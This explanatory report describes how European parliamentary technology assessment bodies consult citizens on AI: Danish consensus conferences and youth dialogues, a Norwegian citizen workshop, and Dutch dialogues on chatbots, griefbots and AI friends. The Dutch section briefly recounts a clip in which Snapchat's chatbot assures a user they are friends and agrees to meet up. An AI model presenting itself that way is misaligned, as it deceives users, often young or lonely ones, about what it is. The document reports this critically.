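# How members of the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network consult citizens on artificial intelligence

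## What is participatory technology assessment, and how do its main methods work?

Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely effects on society and the policy choices it raises. It is meant to inform decisions, usually by a parliament or government. In the 1970s, practitioners mostly saw their job as giving neutral scientific advice, anticipating a technology's harmful effects to limit the damage. In *Making the invisible visible*, Lucivero, Delvenne and van Oudheusden (2019) trace how the work then moved towards dialogue, as environmentalists, feminists, patients' groups and opponents of nuclear power demanded a say in decisions that affected them.

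Participatory technology assessment is the branch of technology assessment in which citizens or affected groups, and not only experts, deliberate and give advice. The argument for including them is that new technologies raise questions that more research cannot settle, such as how much risk is worth accepting for which benefit and who should put up with the disruption. Kaplan, Farooque and colleagues point out in *Designing Participatory Technology Assessments* (2021) that after years of study people fight over genetically modified organisms and nuclear waste as hard as ever, because the disagreement is partly about values.

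The European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA) connects bodies that do technology assessment for parliaments, with 14 full members and 11 associate members. Each member decides whether to consult citizens, and they differ a good deal in how much they do so. *Partizipative Verfahren der Technikfolgen-Abschätzung und parlamentarische Politikberatung* (Hennen, Petermann and Scherz, 2004), a review for the German parliament's assessment office, found that participation was prominent in Denmark, the Netherlands and Switzerland, while the German office relied mainly on experts. The Norwegian Board of Technology's statutes let it choose its own questions and methods, according to its annual report (Teknologirådet, 2025).

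By contrast, EPTA's joint work for the Norwegian Board of Technology's *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2024) was a comparison of policies by professional staff, so its conclusions should not be quoted as the views of a citizens' panel. Nineteen members assessed the same topics: AI in political campaigns and public debate, AI in parliaments and the public sector, and democratic control of AI. A small editorial team combined their contributions for a conference of 27 parliaments in Oslo. The Norwegian board also consulted citizens about AI in election campaigns that year, but in a separate project with its own report.

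### The Danish Board of Technology

The best-known citizen methods come from the Danish Board of Technology, which has been called Democracy X since 2024. Its Danish name was Teknologirådet, which is also the Norwegian board's name. According to EPTA's *Denmark* page, Denmark set up the Board as a statutory body in 1986 and made it independent through an act of 1995. Parliament abolished that act in 2012, and the organisation continued as a private foundation. It had been a full member of EPTA and has been an associate member since 2017. In 2023 it bought and merged with DeltagerDanmark, another participation organisation. Other accounts give slightly different early dates. Participedia, an online collection of participation cases, puts the Board's dissolution in 2011.

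The Danish Board of Technology lost the statutory basis for its subsidy and its ties to parliament when it was abolished in 2012. *The Danish Board of Technology*, Heierbacher's draft case study from about 2002, describes the earlier arrangement. The state paid the Board about 13 million kroner a year, parliament's research committee served as its liaison, members of parliament received its newsletter, and it could organise a public hearing for them at a month or two's notice. The foundation has since had to find its work project by project, and the Danish Board of Technology listed European projects, municipalities, counties and ministries among its clients. EPTA still describes projects that often engage Danish parliamentarians, so contact has continued, but it is no longer automatic.

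Heierbacher found that even before 2012, the Board's work often made no impact in parliament. Members seldom came to the meetings the Board offered, and staff had to keep reminding them that it existed.

### The consensus conference, step by step

A consensus conference is a method in which a small lay panel questions experts in public and writes a joint statement. The name comes from a 1977 American format in which experts assessed medical technologies. The Danes kept the name but replaced the expert panel with a lay one. Lars Klüver, who managed the first Danish conference, told Visscher (2012), in *How to involve ordinary citizens in complex political decisions*, that the idea came up over beers on a Friday. The Board held that conference in 1987, on gene technology in industry and agriculture, and had held 22 by 2002.

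The Board first chose a subject. According to Heierbacher, its governors picked 20 of well over 100 suggestions each year, staff wrote two pages on each of the 20, and six or seven became projects of various kinds. A subject suited a consensus conference if it was topical, could be delimited, depended on expert knowledge and raised unresolved questions of attitude.

In the early 1990s, the Board advertised in newspapers and asked volunteers to write in about themselves. The Co-Intelligence Institute's *Consensus Conference* includes the Board's description of its later procedure. Organisers write to, for example, 1,000 randomly selected people over 18, then choose 14 of those who want to take part, mixing ages, genders, education, occupations and regions.

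The panel then spends two weekends preparing. Members get to know each other and read introductory material, often written by a science journalist. They also write the questions that the conference will answer, which is the main difference between this method and an ordinary hearing. They help choose the experts from a planning committee's list. *Experts on public trial* (Blok, 2007) explains that this committee consists of six to eight specialists and is responsible for keeping the disciplines in balance.

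The public conference follows and usually lasts three or four days. In the three-day version, 12 to 15 experts spend the first day answering the panel's questions. On the second morning, the panel asks individual experts for clarification, and the audience may also ask questions. The panel then spends the rest of the day writing its statement without the experts or the audience, often working until late in the evening to find wording everyone can accept. On the last day, the panel presents the statement to the experts, the audience and the press. Experts may correct factual errors but may not change the opinions in the statement.

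Finally, the Board sends the statement and the experts' papers to members of parliament. *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (Hendriks, 2005) notes that, contrary to a common misconception, parliament has no duty to act on the statement or even to consider it. By Hendriks's count, the exercise takes a panel member about eight days over three months and costs the organiser between $70,000 and $200,000.

One such panel took part in a conference in November 1992 on "technological animals", meaning genetically engineered ones. Richard Sclove, an American advocate of the method, described it in an essay for the Context Institute. The Board's panels at the time had about 15 members. This one attended two background briefings, heard and cross-examined experts for several days, and announced its conclusions at a national press conference. The panel considered it "entirely unacceptable" to engineer new pets,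 but ethical to use the same techniques to develop a treatment for human cancer. Distinguishing between purposes in this way is more useful to a legislator than reporting the percentage in favour of the technology.

Sclove adds that the conclusions influenced later legislation, but he names no law. The Board's own favourite example is a ban on genetic testing for jobs and insurance. Heierbacher tells a narrower version, in which a panel opposed compulsory blood tests for job applicants and parliament banned them in 1992, "partly" because of the conference. Neither account names the conference, although the 1989 one on mapping the human genome fits. Parliament also declined to fund animal gene technology in a research programme after the 1987 conference, and after a 1989 conference on food irradiation it adopted a policy against irradiating anything except dry spices. This sequence suggests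 that the panels had some influence, but it does not show what parliament would have done without them.

### Panels, workshops, polls and CIVISTI

Organisers who want more people, less expense or a different kind of answer have other formats to choose from.

| Format | Who takes part | Time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conference | 10 to 25 people, mixed by background | Two weekends plus three or four days | A joint written statement |
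| Citizens' panel | A dozen to several hundred people, usually chosen by lot | Days to months | Recommendations |
| Citizen workshop | Participants in a moderated meeting; recruitment varies | Often a day or less | A record of views on prepared cases |
| Deliberative poll | A random sample | Two surveys, with information and discussion between them | Figures for opinion before and after |
| CIVISTI | Citizen panels in seven countries | Two rounds, with expert work between them | Citizens' ranking of expert recommendations |

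"Citizens' panel" is the least precise of these terms. A small panel resembles a consensus conference. Health Canada, the Canadian health ministry, describes a panel of a dozen to two dozen non-experts who work towards a common position. It notes that organisers must balance the value of a random sample against that of built-in diversity. In Calgary in 1999, organisers picked 15 people from more than 350 volunteers.

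The German planning cell, which Peter Dienel devised in the early 1970s, is one of the larger methods. Each cell has about 25 people, who spend four days working mostly in groups of five with changing membership. Bavaria ran 18 cells on consumer protection in 2001 and 2002, with 425 people, and paid each of them about $165. The larger numbers leave participants with less control. Hendriks points out that the commissioning body and the organisers fix the topics and speakers in advance, and that the organisers then have to merge the groups' output into one report, which citizens' delegates approve.

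Denmark's citizens' assembly on climate worked on a longer timetable. According to a presentation published by the Danish parliament, the Folketinget, its first round ran online for five months and its second, partly in person, for six weeks. Small groups held discussions without a facilitator. Members voted on the recommendations, 73 according to the presentation, and could choose to back a proposal overall while disagreeing with its details.

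A citizen workshop is much shorter and simpler. Moderators present prepared cases, participants discuss them, and staff record what they think and why. Participants can also make their own proposals, as they did for campaign rules in the Norwegian board's workshop on AI in elections. But in a few hours they have little time to question experts or rewrite the organisers' questions, which matters when interpreting the results.

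In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of people, give them information and time for discussion, and then survey them again. The result is the change in their answers. Participants do not have to agree or write a joint text. The method's weakness, the opposite of the consensus conference's, is that participants can express their views only on scales that someone else wrote.

CIVISTI (Citizen Visions on Science, Technology and Innovation), which the Danish Board coordinated, asked citizens for visions of the future rather than judgments on a technology. Its partners came from Denmark, Finland, Belgium, Malta, Bulgaria, Hungary and Austria. The first round yielded 69 visions, and research groups in Bulgaria and Finland independently analysed what the visions had in common. Experts and stakeholders turned the visions into recommendations for research programmes, and the citizen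 panels then met again to check and rank those recommendations. This second meeting is unusual because in most formats citizens have no part in turning their views into policy. In CIVISTI, they could see what the experts had made of their ideas and give it a low ranking.

The Board also took its methods worldwide with World Wide Views. In 2009, the project held near-simultaneous meetings on climate with about 4,000 people in 38 countries, according to a Folketinget document.

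### Objections and replies

Practitioners concede that a panel of 15 people is too small to represent a country statistically. Sclove replies that the panel only advises, and that hearing from 15 varied citizens is better than hearing from none, which he saw as the norm in American technology policy. Hendriks adds that organisers aim for diversity rather than statistical representation because a mixed group is less likely to reinforce the views it already holds. Both replies hold if everyone treats the result as considered advice, but not if a press release presents it as what "the Danes" want. Neither reply addresses self-selection. People who give up two weekends and attend a long conference to discuss gene therapy are not typical, however well the organisers balance their ages.

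In *Consensus conferences and technological animals* (1998), Klüver argued that lay panels do as good a job as an ethicist could and have more political credibility than any single academic. He ran these conferences professionally, which is a reason to treat his view with some caution, but the 1992 verdict on animals is at least consistent with it.

The way organisers frame the issue is the more serious worry, partly because it is hard to see from outside. Lucivero and colleagues argue that participatory exercises tend to treat citizens as competent only on values, and seldom invite them to challenge how experts select and present the facts. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France*, a comparison of two conferences held in 1998, concluded that their democratic content depended heavily on how the organisers had first framed the issue.

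The panel does write its own questions and pick its own experts, which is the standard reply to this criticism and a real advantage over planning cells. But it picks the experts from a list drawn up by others, and Hendriks notes that citizens find even this hard and that organisers usually help. Blok's study of a 2003 Danish conference gives the reply better support, because it suggests that a panel can question the framing of an issue if someone has put critics on the list. The conference was about environmental economics, the practice of putting a money value on nature. Because the organisers had invited dissenting experts, economists had to justify assumptions that they normally take for granted, and by Blok's account the citizens thought they did not do it very well.

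The last objection is to the search for consensus. A group that must produce one text by the end of the night may hide its disagreements, or its quieter members may give way. In *Nations at ease with radical knowledge*, Horst and Irwin (2010) treat the search for consensus as a political ideal rooted in Danish ideas of the common good, and they are wary of governments that adopt deliberation in the hope that controversy will go away.

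Practitioners answer that nobody forces panels to agree. *The Danish Consensus Conference* (2026) describes consensus as growing out of deliberation, without a majority vote or bargaining. According to Hendriks, Danish organisers aim to see how close a panel can come to agreement, while organisers elsewhere record majority and minority positions. Her best example is a 2001 German conference on genetic diagnosis, where all eleven women on the panel opposed testing embryos before implantation and all but one of the men supported it. Expert committees had not revealed that split, and a single agreed paragraph would have hidden it. This seems a good argument for always publishing dissent, but the Board's own description of the method makes no provision for it.

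### What an exercise can produce

Any of these methods can have three kinds of result, and success on one is no evidence of success on the others.

Evaluations that Hendriks reviewed report that many participants learn about the issue and change their preferences. Only formats that survey participants before and after, such as the deliberative poll, are designed to measure this change. After a consensus conference, an outsider knows the panel's conclusions but has to guess what its members thought at the start.

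Recommendations are easier to find because they are usually published. Their weight depends on whether citizens drafted them line by line, staff wrote them as a summary, or experts proposed them and citizens ranked them.

Uptake, the traceable use of a citizen recommendation by a parliament, government or other decision-maker, is the hardest to establish because other advisers may have recommended the same thing. Even in Denmark, which had a statutory board close to parliament, the record was modest. Heierbacher cites a survey in which 75% of members of parliament knew of consensus conferences and about half of those had attended one, but only 13% of those who knew the method thought it sometimes led to parliamentary debates or initiatives. Elsewhere, Hendriks found little evidence of substantial effects on policy. Dryzek and Tucker, in *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, compared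 conferences on genetically modified food in Denmark, France and the United States and found that the potential of such panels varied greatly with the political system. Timing also matters. Some of the Danish Board's reports reached parliament years before it took up the issue, and others arrived a few months after the decision.

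## What have the Danish consultations on AI asked, and what did participants answer?

The Danish Board of Technology came to AI through its work on neuroscience. From 2013 to 2023, it ran public engagement for the Human Brain Project, a large EU research programme on the brain and on computing inspired by it. The Board's consultation on military uses of brain research (2017–2018) and its citizen dialogues on AI (2019) were both part of that project. Participants answered before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so their answers predate generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request. Only the youth dialogue of 2024 and the citizen labs of 2026 came later.

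### Brain research and its military uses

EU funding rules barred the Human Brain Project from military work, but others could still use its results for military purposes. "Dual use" usually refers to this kind of military use, but the Board also included political, security and intelligence uses. It asked citizens what the project should do about all of these.

According to the Danish Board of Technology's *Citizens consulted on how to deal with possible dual use*, 2,289 people took part. Between September and December 2017, 2,048 of them answered an online consultation that explained the research and its dilemmas with texts and a video. The other 241 received reading material and then attended full-day workshops with trained facilitators, held in eight countries in November 2017 and March 2018. The Board counts 12 countries in all, but its two lists include only 11 different ones.

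About nine in ten participants filled in an online form, and the rest spent a day discussing the subject. The Board promoted the online part in ten countries and does not mention drawing a sample, so it is safest to treat the online respondents as volunteers.

Participants widely supported research in neuroscience and brain-inspired computing, but worried about who else might use it. Their most common concerns were surveillance, privacy and hacking; artificial intelligence; and social and political control. AI came up as a general worry in answer to a question about brain research, so the result is weak evidence of European opinion on any particular use of AI.

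Workshop participants also made recommendations and named who should carry them out. They wanted international regulation, ethical guidelines and a standing body to monitor and enforce them. The Board had asked about misuse of results, but participants also wanted a broader debate about which research should get public money and whose interests it should serve.

This consultation has the clearest institutional follow-up of the four projects, though all of it happened inside the Human Brain Project. Inga Ulnicane describes this follow-up in a chapter of *Ethics and Society in Brain Research* (2023), edited by Bitsch. The project's ethics team published an opinion on responsible dual use in 2018, drawing on research, expert workshops and public engagement. The directorate then set up a Dual Use Working Group, which met every two months, trained researchers and gave them a place to raise concerns.

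It is hard to say how much of this came from citizens. The opinion was new mainly in looking beyond military uses to political, security and intelligence ones, but the Board had already included those categories in its questions. The Board also collected the citizens' views, and its staff co-wrote the opinion that responded to them. Participants had asked for an international body with enforcement powers, which is much more than an internal working group.

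### AI 360 and EuropeSay

In March 2019, the Board brought experts in law, ethics, social science, culture, politics and economics to Copenhagen for a workshop called AI 360. No lay panel took part. The Danish Board of Technology's *AI 360* lists what the experts recommended, and some of it is quite specific:

- online anonymity by default, and a national system through which people could give or revoke consent to the use of their data
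- case-by-case approval of algorithms, on the model of the rules for chemicals and gene technology
- compulsory tests for bias, with the results in companies' annual reports
- an AI ombudsperson, and tokens that workers could exchange for retraining

The experts also saw no good answer, in the short or the long term, to the unequal distribution of AI's benefits and risks. They saw no good answer to problems with social cohesion and inclusion in the period to 2025 either.

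The workshop report became the basis for EuropeSay, a set of citizen dialogues on AI that the Board ran from 1 October to 31 December 2019. Experts shaped the agenda before any citizen saw it, whereas in a consensus conference the lay panel writes the questions.

EuropeSay introduced meetings that anyone could host. According to the Danish Board of Technology's *EuropeSay*, a host invited four to eight friends, relatives, colleagues or people from the sports club to any place with an internet connection. The host opened an online platform and shared the link, and the group followed the on-screen instructions for about two and a half hours. Short texts and videos alternated with discussion, and participants answered a set of questions at the end of each round. The host joined in on equal terms and had no other duties once the meeting had begun.

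This removes the two largest costs of a citizen meeting, the venue and the facilitator, and there is no limit on the number of meetings. It may also reach people who would never attend a conference, and some of them will speak more freely among friends.

This format makes the participants less representative. Hosts are people who would like to spend an evening on AI ethics, and they recruit from their own circle. Friends tend to resemble one another in age, education and politics, so the groups are less mixed than organisers of a consensus conference aim for. The answers are also not independent of each other. The Board planned for more than 700 citizens from 14 EU member states, which in groups of five to nine means about 78 to 140 social circles, or roughly six to ten per country. Weighting by age or gender cannot correct for this. The Board nevertheless promised policymakers knowledge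 of "what the European population actually thinks", which the design could not deliver.

The figure of 700 was a target set before the meetings, not a count of participants. The Danish Board of Technology published the results as *Insight into Europeans' informed and considered views on Artificial Intelligence*, but its *Human Brain Project* page lists only the report's title, without the turnout or the answers.

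The nearest thing to uptake of the participants' answers is another opinion from the same ethics team, the Human Brain Project's *Opinion on Trust and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, which the Board co-wrote. Work on it began in 2019, and it was published in 2021 with six recommendations to the project. A chapter in Bitsch's anthology lists workshops with citizens among the opinion's sources, along with webinars, policymakers and scientists. Three of the recommendations propose research on selling AI tools and transferring them abroad, and project staff followed these up with interviews, a survey of AI researchers and a workshop in 2022. The chapter doesn't link any of the six recommendations to an answer from EuropeSay.

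For its last round in the project, in 2021 and 2022, the Board kept the self-hosted meetings and added one-day workshops in which citizens worked alone in the first session and with experts in the second. Staff wrote that citizens and experts needed closer contact for anyone to use the results. For the same reason, they chose the topic, the sharing of health data for brain research, together with the project's researchers. More than 450 citizens and 25 experts in six countries took part.

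### The youth dialogue on generative AI

For the youth dialogue, Democracy X first planned a five-hour Sunday workshop on ChatGPT, chatbots as friends, and deepfakes (realistic AI-made videos or images of things that never happened). In spring 2024, it invited people aged 15 to 25 through youth organisations, Facebook groups and boarding schools, but cancelled the workshop after getting few replies. A pilot with 18 upper-secondary students took place in September, but they asked each other few questions, possibly because an unfamiliar adult led the discussion.

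Democracy X then took the EuropeSay format into schools, where the participants already were. Its partners were the Danish Data Ethics Council and the foundation TrygFonden. Holm, Neuhaus and Bitsch (2025), in *Den Nationale Ungedialog om Generativ AI*, report the results and are unusually frank about what went wrong. (They call it the method's first use in Denmark, although the anthology that Bitsch edited lists Denmark among the countries in the 2021–2022 round.)

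Staff sent 247 invitations to school employees, from secretaries to principals, and six institutions took part. Between 4 and 29 November 2024, students sat in groups of about six for a planned 90 minutes and worked through three themes: AI at school, deepfakes, and personal relationships. For each theme, they read some information, discussed it, and wrote individual answers. They then watched a video of a dilemma, and discussed and wrote again. Writing individually let them say what they might not say in front of classmates.

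The 361 participants were on average 18.6 years old, and 59% were women. Three quarters attended the general academic upper-secondary programme, and 222 came from Southern Denmark. Holm and colleagues did not aim for a representative sample and warn against treating the results as statistics about young Danes.

The percentages also need to be read with caution, because they show only how many students raised a point in free-text answers to ten open questions. Staff used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to sort the answers into themes, and drew their main conclusions from those themes. The model then classified each answer as agreeing, possibly agreeing or not agreeing with a conclusion, and the report counts only the clear agreements. The figure for time pressure therefore means that 45% of students mentioned it. The other 55% may be just as stressed but have written about something else.

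| Theme | What participants wrote | Share |
|---|---|---|
| School | AI is a good help | 52% |
| School | School is pressured, and AI eases it | 45% |
| School | AI has clear limitations | 24% |
| School | AI lowers their motivation or ability to learn | 20% |
| Deepfakes | Worry about the effect on society in future | 42% |
| Deepfakes | Worry about telling real from fake | 38% |
| Deepfakes | Fear of becoming a target themselves | 25% |
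| Deepfakes | Have clearly seen one | just under 14% |
| Relationships | Have not used AI in relationships with others | 81% |
| Relationships | AI is fundamentally not human | 63% |
| Relationships | Fear that social relationships will suffer | 54% |
| Relationships | Worry about their data | 32% |
| Relationships | Use AI for private or relationship matters | 4% |

The written answers about school are more useful than the numbers. Students used AI to summarise hard texts, to get started on assignments, and to avoid waiting for a busy teacher. Several described how this help turned into dependence, and one wrote of a brain that had become "far too lazy". One in five mentioned that each teacher sets their own rules. Others said their school banned AI but nearly everyone used it anyway. One group proposed letting students ask for longer deadlines, because many who use AI do so out of stress.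 A survey about AI would probably not have included this recommendation about workload as an option.

Participants worried about deepfakes far more than their experience of them would suggest. Those who had seen any mostly described jokes, such as American presidents playing Minecraft. Some had heard of fake nude pictures of other people, but nobody reported being the victim of a deepfake. About 75% of the women expressed concern, compared with about 40% of the men. The women more often feared for themselves, while the men wrote about mistrust and polarisation. One of the discussion questions prompted some of this worry by asking whether anything about deepfakes made participants uneasy or worried. That does not explain the gap between women and men as easily, because both answered the same questions.

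Participants were most emphatic about relationships. They called AI companionship fake, cold and superficial, and one thought that breaking up by a text message from ChatGPT was the worst thing you could do to a person. A fifth could still imagine acceptable uses, such as helping someone with social anxiety rehearse a conversation. A handful had asked a chatbot about pregnancy, about stress, or about how to comfort a friend whose mother had cancer. The 4% figure is probably too low, because it includes only clear statements from people who had just discussed the subject with their classmates.

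Finally, the organisers asked what mattered most for the public debate. Half of the participants wanted more knowledge and a public position on generative AI, and a third wanted more attention to recognising AI-made content. A fifth asked for rules, a fifth for proper teaching, and a tenth for deepfakes to be banned or regulated. Many other answers were about how individuals should use AI responsibly. Holm and colleagues left these out because they wanted messages for society, so the list gives more weight to public action, and less to personal responsibility, than the participants' answers did as a whole.

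The organisers' evaluation of their method is mixed. Usable answers fell from 358 on the first question to 270 on the last. One group of eight wrote a single joint answer, which staff copied eight times so that it would count as eight. When staff checked GPT-4o's counts by hand, they found slightly more agreement than the counts showed, so they call the percentages conservative. This check covered only counting errors. GPT-4o also produced the themes, and a person reading all the answers might have grouped them differently.

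Participants rated how far they had taken in new perspectives on a scale from 0 to 7. Most chose scores near the middle, with more at the low end than at the high end, and Holm and colleagues concede that the dialogue did not change much. About a third found the information material the most thought-provoking part, about a third chose their classmates' views, and 17% chose their own reflections. These results modestly support the idea that information and discussion add something to a questionnaire. They do not show that anyone changed their mind, because nobody recorded participants' opinions at the start. Organisers of deliberative polls do record them, as in the Danish poll on AI that TrygFonden (2024) reported on.

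Teachers liked the format overall, but many groups finished in an hour. Without a facilitator, teachers found it hard to step in and keep students going, and younger students struggled to tell the abstract questions apart. At one institution, students who had already started a course on AI talked for two hours without a break, which suggests that 90 minutes is short for people who begin with little knowledge.

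The Danish parliament's Children and Education Committee listed the report as annex 211 for the 2024–25 session, which made it available to members but doesn't show that any of them used it. The organisers had also planned a series of policy discussions with academics and politicians for spring 2025.

The Danish education agency published its recommendations on AI for upper-secondary and vocational schools in November 2024, two months before the report came out, so they are not clear evidence that the agency acted on the participants' demand for common rules.

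### Citizen labs on a public-service assistant

The newest project asks citizens about something more concrete, an AI assistant for digital public services that the Danish state's digital taskforce for AI is working on. Democracy X is running citizen labs on the assistant with CAISA, the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Society. The project runs from February to December 2026, according to EPTA's *Citizen labs for a an AI based digital assistant*. The labs ask what citizens think of such an assistant, what they hope and fear, and which values and principles should guide its development and introduction.

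EPTA's entry describes this purpose but gives no results. It also doesn't say how many people take part, how the organisers recruit them or how long a lab lasts, which readers will need to know to judge the findings.

The design has a clear advantage over the earlier consultations because it concerns a particular system that is still being built. Officials could act on a recommendation, and outsiders could check whether they did. But the main decision seems to have been made before the consultation. EPTA writes that the assistant "will be embedded" in public services, so citizens can advise on how to build it but perhaps not on whether it should be built.

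The answers may well depend on the service. In a representative survey of 1,300 Danes by the Digital Democracy Centre at the University of Southern Denmark, a third would let an AI decide immediately whether they could have a building permit, but only a fifth would let one diagnose them and write a prescription. The researchers advise against a single solution for the whole public sector. A survey of that kind can measure the difference between permits and prescriptions, while the organisers of a lab have time to ask people why they would let an AI make one decision but not the other, and what would change their minds.

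## What have citizens told the Norwegian and Dutch institutes about AI?

In 2025, the Norwegian Board of Technology asked citizens about hypothetical future public services, whereas the Danish citizen labs of 2026 concern an assistant that officials are already working on. The Rathenau Instituut's *Hoeveel pixels is een knuffel?* ("How many pixels is a hug?"), published in 2026, draws on Dutch citizen dialogues about how chatbots that can play a friend or a dead relative could affect friendship and mourning.

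### Norway: AI in public services

The Norwegian Board of Technology's *Citizen Workshop* (2025) reports on a discussion among 26 citizens whom the Norwegian board had selected at random. They sat in five groups, each with a moderator from the board, and talked through three invented cases:

- a digital companion for pregnant women
- a personalised AI psychologist
- predictive interventions for young people, in which services use data to judge who may run into trouble and step in beforehand

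The cases differ in how much choice people have. A pregnant woman can ignore her digital companion, but a teenager may never learn that a social worker visited because of a prediction.

The board found a fundamentally positive attitude to AI in public services, along with dilemmas that participants wanted the authorities to handle carefully. Everyone also filled in a survey on questions that the cases raised. In a group of 26, one person changing their mind moves a result by almost four percentage points, so the participants' advice is more useful than any percentage. They gave the authorities eight pieces of it:

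1. Ensure strong data security and privacy.
2. Let AI supplement human professionals, but not always replace them.
3. Use AI to make services simpler.
4. Spend the resources it frees on better services.
5. Start where the consequences are small.
6. Be cautious with predictive analytics.
7. Give everyone equal access to AI-based services.
8. Have municipalities work together on shared solutions.

Any expert committee would have included some of this advice, such as keeping people's data safe. Other items are more informative. The advice on professionals includes the words "not always", which accepts that AI may sometimes replace a person. The advice on freed-up resources responds to the government's argument that public services need AI because they face more tasks with limited means. Participants accepted this argument on the condition that the savings go back into the services.

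The advice to start small applies to the board's own cases, because mistakes by an AI psychologist or by a system that singles out young people for intervention could do serious harm. Predictive analytics is the only kind of AI that the participants warned against by name, which suggests that the case about young people troubled them most. However, a list of agreed advice can't show how opinion was divided within the five groups.

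The board wrote the cases, led the discussions and summarised the results. Participants could object to a proposed service but did not choose which services to discuss. All three cases were about personal support, and a workshop on tax inspections or building permits might have produced different results.

No Norwegian ministry or municipality appears to have credited the workshop for a decision. The advice on predictive analytics would be easier to trace in later decisions if it listed the predictions authorities should avoid or the safeguards that would make a prediction acceptable.

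An earlier Norwegian deliberative poll measured how participants' views changed, which the workshop could not do. The political scientist Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues reported in 2024 that participants were more supportive of AI overall after learning about its use in refugee placement, a welfare-to-work programme and parole. The researchers also surveyed a control group, which makes it less likely that the news or the repetition of the questions caused the change.

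The workshop's positive mood is hard to interpret because the 26 participants may have arrived well disposed towards AI or been won over by the discussion, and a single survey can't show which. The poll can show this, at least for the three uses of AI it covered. But greater support for AI in parole decisions gives a minister no guidance on what to do next, unlike the advice to "start where the consequences are small".

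### The Dutch dialogues: who took part

The Dutch interior ministry asked the institute to run a four-year programme of dialogues on the digital future. The institute held the first dialogues, on social relationships, in four provinces. Dialogues on democracy and the living environment will follow in the other eight provinces.

The main events were two one-day citizens' panels, in Groningen in November 2024 and in Rotterdam in February 2025. Each had 48 participants, at six tables of eight. Staff also ran 14 shorter sessions in places such as secondary schools, a library, a church community, a community centre and meeting places of an organisation for people with mild intellectual disabilities.

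The Rathenau Instituut says about 130 people attended the local sessions, but the numbers on its map of the sessions add up to 194. Of those 194 people, 133 were school pupils, so the lower figure may include only pupils. If the map is right, about two thirds of the people at the local sessions were pupils.

According to the Rathenau Instituut's *Methodologie bij het rapport 'Hoeveel pixels is een knuffel?'*, the research agency Motivaction recruited the panel members from its own database and, where necessary, through social media. Candidates answered questions about their politics, use of technology and ideas about the future. The agency then chose a group that was mixed in these respects as well as in age and type of area.

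This is a sensible way to include people who disagree, since people of different ages and from different towns may still think alike. It does not produce a random sample, and people who sign up with a research agency may be unusually willing to give their opinions. The host organisations invited the participants for the local sessions. The institute wanted a wide range of views and did not try to measure how common each one was, so its findings cannot be turned into percentages of the Dutch population.

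### A day that began without technology

Panel members spent the first part of the day only on relationships. Working in pairs, they wrote down up to four values that mattered to them in love, friendship, family life, and death and farewell. The institute supplied a list of values for people who find it hard to put theirs into words.

Participants then visited a small exhibition of film clips, posters and technologies they could try, including a chatbot that gave relationship advice. Experts appeared in short videos. Back at their tables, participants discussed whether any of their values had become more or less important. In the last part of the day, they wrote down what they expected digital society to look like in 2070 and what they wanted it to look like. They ended by considering the next 10 to 15 years and who should be responsible for what.

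Because of the exhibition, moderators did not have to act as experts. It also included fictional scenarios, partly to stop people with more technical knowledge from dominating. But participants can't question a video as a consensus conference panel can question an expert. They also depended on the organisers' choice of examples, some of which were provocative, such as a promotional film for Friend, a pendant that listens all day and chats with its wearer, which a pupil called sad.

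Starting with values may have influenced the answers too. Someone who has spent the morning describing what makes a friendship real may be more likely to find a chatbot lacking in the afternoon. When the Rathenau Instituut explained why it set up the programme, it named authenticity and social contact as values that debates about technology neglect, and both are prominent in its findings. The findings could still be right, but participants might have given these values less weight if the day had begun with convenience or cost.

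### What participants said

Participants judged a technology mainly by the role it played in a relationship. The grouping below comes from the institute, whose researchers first sorted the material by subject, then rearranged it when they found that the same worries kept coming up.

| Role of the technology | Examples | What participants valued | What worried them |
|---|---|---|---|
| It connects people | Video calls, dating sites, location sharing, holograms | Staying close at a distance, and control over what others learn about you | Not knowing who is really there, and children who are never out of their parents' sight |
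| It helps people in their social lives | Practice in virtual reality, therapy chatbots, a robot seal for people with dementia | Quick help, and relief for carers | Dependence, loss of privacy, and deceiving vulnerable people |
| It becomes the relationship | AI friends and partners, long-term simulations of the dead | Someone who listens without judging | No contradiction or equality, and the loss of social skills |

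Many Dutch participants liked the idea of a digital listener, particularly because care services are short of staff. One woman consulted ChatGPT about problems in her relationship because she had few people to discuss them with. But participants wanted a therapy chatbot to be a stopgap until someone could see a human therapist, and they wanted only human professionals to judge what help someone needs. Norwegian participants also wanted AI to supplement professionals, but did not rule out AI replacing them in some cases.

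People disagreed more about deception. In the local sessions, staff showed a clip of a man calming his wife, who has dementia, with Paro, a robotic toy seal that responds to touch and sound. One participant in the church session said she would never use it because she is firmly against lying. Most thought that whether to use it depended on the situation, and one compared using it to giving a child a toy to free your hands for a moment.

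They were more reluctant about griefbots, which simulate a dead person from material such as messages, photos and recordings. Participants feared that a griefbot would keep people from letting go, or that memories of the bot would gradually replace memories of the person. They also wanted to decide for themselves what happens to their data after death. But one was content to leave that decision to family, and others thought mourners should be free to use a griefbot if it helps them.

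Citizens objected most strongly to AI friends and partners. Pupils watched a clip in which Snapchat's chatbot assured a user that they were friends and agreed to meet up. "It should know what it is," one said. Adults objected most to the lack of friction, because a real friend sometimes tells you what you don't want to hear. They also pointed out that a company with something to sell is behind every chatbot, so the relationship can never be equal. Danish students had reacted similarly in the youth dialogue that autumn. One Dutch participant was less sure and would try an AI friend if that became normal.

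Participants' opinions changed as they talked. At first, they often thought that chatbots could help lonely people, though they didn't want one themselves. They came to see loneliness as a reason for caution, because lonely people are easier to exploit and a chatbot doesn't address the cause of their loneliness. In the end, they expected a chatbot to make matters worse. People who had chosen harmony and empathy as values in friendship also changed their views, deciding after the exhibition that harmony has to leave room for disagreement.

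A questionnaire filled in at the start of the day would not have recorded this second thought. But the evidence for it is the organisers' account of the conversations. The researchers in the Norwegian poll measured the change in opinion, but nobody did so here or checked whether people still felt the same a month later.

A large majority of participants felt that they had no control over the digital future, and they found it much easier to describe futures they feared than ones they wanted. The institute had designed the day to counter the idea that technology simply happens to people but, judging by this result, one day was not enough.

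When discussing responsibility, participants suggested things they could do themselves, such as learning to program and seeing friends in person more often. They also wanted research into the long-term effects of relationships with machines. But they focused mostly on the government, which they wanted to set stricter rules on privacy, dependence and the protection of vulnerable groups. Participants at one table in Groningen wanted griefbots to follow medical guidelines and be available only under professional supervision. One participant asked whether developing chatbots was the right thing to spend money on if the aim was to reduce loneliness.

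### What the institute concluded

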